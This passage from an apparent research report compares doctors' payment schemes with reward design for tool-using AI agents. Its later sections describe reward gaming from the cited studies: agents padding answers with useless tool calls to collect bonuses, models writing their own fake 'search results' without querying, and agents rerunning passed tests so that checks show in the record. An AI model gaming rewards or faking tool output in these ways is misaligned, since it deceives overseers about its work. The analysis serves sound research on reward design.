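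| 10, whatever the services | 0 | 3.33 | 78% |

Every mixture was significantly better for patients than the pure method it replaced. But the proportions mattered a great deal, and the two mixtures closest to the pure methods hardly helped. The experimenters could choose good proportions because they knew how many services each patient needed, which an insurer doesn't know. The students also varied widely in how much they valued the patient's benefit, so a single rate wouldn't suit them all.

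Outside the laboratory, the Danish and Quebec reforms described earlier had effects in the direction the theory predicts. Brosig-Koch and colleagues cite a few studies in which mixed payment led doctors to provide fewer but better services than pure fee-for-service did, but warn that this evidence is also hard to interpret because doctors chose how they were paid.

Mixing types of payment can also be expensive. Rudmik and colleagues report that Canadian provinces mostly added new kinds of payment to existing fees. A capitation scheme in Ontario would have given a family doctor $328,000, compared with average gross fees of $226,200 for a practice of the same size. Adding a payment on top of full fees differs from Ellis and McGuire's mixture, which lowers the fixed payment as the fee rises.

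### Fees for prevention

A fee can be useful when doctors provide too little of a service. Vaccination is the standard example, as in Cochrane's finding on child immunisation, but the evidence on prevention in general is mixed. *The Linkages Between Reimbursement and Prevention* (Zwaagstra Salvado, van Elten and van Raaij, 2021) reviewed 27 studies and could not link either fee-for-service or salary to more prevention overall.

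The best result for fees came from a comparison of 14 European countries, where people in fee-for-service systems were more likely to have flu vaccinations and bowel cancer screening. But countries that pay doctors differently also differ in many other ways, so the fees may not be the cause.

Some Canadian studies found that fee-for-service did worse than capitation or salary. Kiran and colleagues found that 39.7% of patients with diabetes in capitated practices with care teams got the recommended monitoring, compared with 31.6% in enhanced fee-for-service practices. Breast screening was also more common in the capitated practices (76.6% against 71.5%). The teams probably explain much of the difference, because monitoring improved faster in those practices than in capitated practices without teams. Liddy and colleagues found that the odds of good diabetes care were 2.4 times as high with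 salaried doctors as with fee-for-service doctors. In a study by Dahrouge and colleagues, differences between payment methods disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other features of the practice, such as shorter patient lists and electronic reminders.

Bonuses for particular services have had modest and inconsistent effects. Li and colleagues found that Canadian bonuses raised bowel cancer screening by 8.5 percentage points and adult vaccination by 2.8 points, but did not significantly change toddler vaccination. Kiran and colleagues found no significant change in cancer screening after Canadian bonuses that cost about $110 million between 2006 and 2010.

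Zwaagstra Salvado and colleagues conclude that a fee suits prevention that is easy to specify, and that a payment per person (capitation) suits work such as advice on diet. One American study supports the second conclusion, finding that visits were more likely to include patient education in practices that got more than 75% of their income from capitation. A vaccine is close to ideal for a fee because the payer knows who should have it and how many doses are enough, a clear limit that few tool calls have.

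### Paying a bonus only for right answers

AI developers often try to limit a bonus for tool use by giving it only when the final answer is right. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this condition by training a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two long answers, using search tools for Wikipedia, research papers and medical literature. The model received a reward of 1 for a right choice and up to 0.5 more for suitable tool selection, but only if the choice was right.

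When the researchers removed the condition, the model searched too much in both training and testing. When they removed the tool reward altogether, the model avoided its tools, gave shorter responses and made less accurate choices, a pattern they call "lazy searching". Doubling the conditional bonus did not significantly change accuracy. Hu and colleagues don't report how many searches the model made in each case, so the experiment shows only the direction of both effects.

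The condition stops an agent from collecting the bonus on wrong answers, but the agent can still add a useless call to an answer it already knows. In some cases it can even gain by using a tool that makes it less accurate. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be its chances of a right answer without and with the tool, and let the bonus add a share λ to the reward for a right answer. Using the tool raises the expected reward whenever

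*p*₁·(1 + λ) > *p*₀

If λ is 0.5 and the agent is right 90% of the time without the tool, it gains from using the tool as long as its accuracy with the tool stays above 60%. The conditional bonus in *DeepEyes* (2025) can be larger. In the version that *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* used for comparison, the bonus equals the reward for the answer, so the agent would still gain if its accuracy fell to just over 45%. The bonus is also the same whichever tool the agent uses, which may help explain why DeepEyes did about as well with random crops as with the right ones.

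Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, compared this kind of bonus with a reward for answers alone. They trained Mini-o3, a model that had already learned to zoom, on 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional positions of objects in photographs. With the reward for answers alone, the share of attempts that used the zoom fell from about 20% early in training to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. With the bonus, the model used the zoom constantly but was only slightly more accurate.

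Forbidding the zoom throughout training gave 58.1%, 1.1 points less than letting the agent stop using it. Kim and colleagues suggest that early tool use, like scaffolding, helps the model learn and then becomes unnecessary, but such a small gap is weak evidence for this. Their best result came from encouraging more varied attempts, and tool use still declined.

A project called PixelReasoner uses a bonus for tool use that shrinks as tool use becomes more common. The bonus is proportional to *H* − *u*, where *H* is a target rate and *u* is the share of attempts at the question that use the tool, and it is zero once *u* reaches *H*. If *H* is 30%, an agent that uses the tool in 10% of attempts gets twice the bonus of one that uses it in 20%. This prevents a runaway increase in tool use, but useless calls still earn the bonus while use is below the target, and somebody has to choose the target.

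None of these conditions teaches an agent to use a tool well. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen or calling tools directly. A bonus for tool calls raised the use of spreadsheet tools from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but accuracy on new tasks did not improve. Nearly all the calls ran without an error, yet none of the 23 attempts at a complex find-and-replace did what the task required. To learn to use a tool well, an agent needs better examples or a reward that depends on the result.

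### Paying early, or only once

If a bonus is meant to get an agent to try a tool, the developer can remove the bonus once the agent uses the tool habitually. In *R1-Searcher*, Song and colleagues rewarded searching only in a short first stage. When they skipped that stage, their Llama model answered every question without searching.

Even this brief bonus needed safeguards, because the models sometimes wrote their own "search results" without sending a query. Song and colleagues responded by setting strict format rules. In the second stage, an attempt that broke them lost 2 points, twice what a perfect answer could earn.

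How well a staged bonus works depends on the reward for answers that follows it. One of the models averaged 60.6% on three sets of questions when the reward gave partial credit for overlapping words, but 39.7% when it gave credit only for exact matches. Harder training questions also led to more searches.

The habit may last too long or not long enough. The film-trailer agent with the fading process reward was still making almost twice as many calls as the outcome-only agent long after the reward had ended. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 65,000 examples of tool use and then with GRPO. By step 300, the model had stopped calling its tools. A second model, which received a line of placeholder text instead of each returned image, still used its tools in 75% of attempts.

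Before the GRPO training, that second model had done about as well as the first, averaging slightly higher on six tests (71.2% against 69.8%). Shao and colleagues think most of the benefit came from the model stating, before each call, where it would look and for what. If so, a bonus per call would be an inefficient way to get a model to plan. They trained each version only once, and on tasks where the image may add little to that plan.

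Rewarding each tool only once caps the total bonus, as a vaccination schedule caps the fees a doctor can collect for shots. An agent with five tools can earn at most five bonuses, and calling the same tool 18 times earns nothing extra. But the agent can still try every tool once in case one earns a bonus, as the agents that rotated upright images did. *S1-VL*'s repaired reward has a similar weakness.

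A developer may not need a bonus if the model can learn the habit from examples. Guo and colleagues had to start their image agents on worked examples because training from scratch failed. But examples alone are a weak substitute for reward. Song and colleagues trained one model only on examples, and it averaged 50.1% on the same three sets of questions, more than ten points below its counterpart trained by reinforcement. It was also worse at judging when to search.

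### Checks that the score doesn't value

Some checks are worth far more than they add to the success rate. Suppose a coding agent that skips its tests does serious damage in one task out of 200, and the damage is as bad as 100 failed tasks. If a success is worth 1, running the tests is worth 0.5 per task. But if the reward counts the damage as one ordinary failure, the tests add only 0.005. A penalty of 0.05 per call, like the one that worked well in mathematics, would then train the agent to skip tests worth ten times the penalty.

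If running the tests carries no penalty, training doesn't discourage them, but it gives little encouragement to run them either. If eight attempts all skip the tests, there is a 96% chance that none does damage. Under GRPO, a much larger penalty for damage barely helps. If one attempt in eight does damage and the other seven succeed, the bad attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it loses one point or 100, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

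Developers can instead make the rare failure common during training, for example by planting faults that only the tests reveal in a tenth of the tasks. Running the tests would then raise the success rate enough for an outcome reward to reinforce testing. This is better than a bonus for testing because it rewards finding the fault. It works only for failures the developer has thought of and the grader can detect.

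Citations let a reader check an answer but don't make it more correct, so a grader that marks only the answer gives the same reward with or without them. A bonus for each citation would encourage an agent to cite whatever it found. The natural solution is to make the citations part of the result and reward them only if the cited passages support the answer, as Ma and colleagues did in *Proof-of-Use*.

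The same danger applies to any check meant to reassure an overseer. If the agent is rewarded whenever the check appears in the record, it can earn the reward by rerunning a test it has already passed. A better rule would reward a test run only if the code has changed since the last run and the agent fixes any failures the run reveals. If a check is nearly always worth running, the surrounding software can run it before accepting the work, so there is no need to reward the agent for running it.

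The evidence that rewarding outcomes makes agents drop valuable checks is indirect. In the closest case, the zoom experiment, the agent stopped looking more closely as its accuracy rose. Its transcripts would then no longer have shown readers where it looked, although the lost close-ups may have had no other value. Some evidence points the other way, since the mathematics model that Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained wrote "let's check" more often without any bonus for doing so. Checks that visibly improve the answer can probably survive without a bonus, so the case for rewarding checks separately is strongest when their benefit is rare or goes to someone else.

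### The methods compared

The table summarises the main ways to reward an agent. The evidence in the last column includes results that count against a method.

| Method | What the payer or developer must measure | Typical failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus per action | Which steps the agent took | Repeated or useless steps, and attempts that never finish | With no penalty for extra calls, the chemistry agent made 18.3 calls per question when it needed 3.15 |
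| Outcome reward | The quality of the final result | Keeps useless steps that cost the agent nothing, and may drop checks whose value the grader misses | Zeng and colleagues later removed 61% to 67% of calls with little change in accuracy |
| Budget or fixed payment | The total cost, and how difficult the task is | Leaves out useful steps, or avoids costly cases | In Medicare's randomised trial for joint replacement, spending fell by 3.1% and complications did not change significantly |
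| Appropriateness criteria | The facts that decide whether a step is justified | Many cases fit no rule, and agents can adjust the facts | Alerts cut targeted scans by 6% in a randomised trial, and an AI judge's penalties nearly eliminated needless searches on mathematics problems |
| Mixture | Both the result and the steps, and how far the agent undervalues the result | A useless step added to a result that is already secure, or a badly chosen balance | In the experiment by Brosig-Koch and colleagues, the best mixtures gave patients 91% to 94% of the possible benefit, compared with 73% under fees and 78% under capitation |
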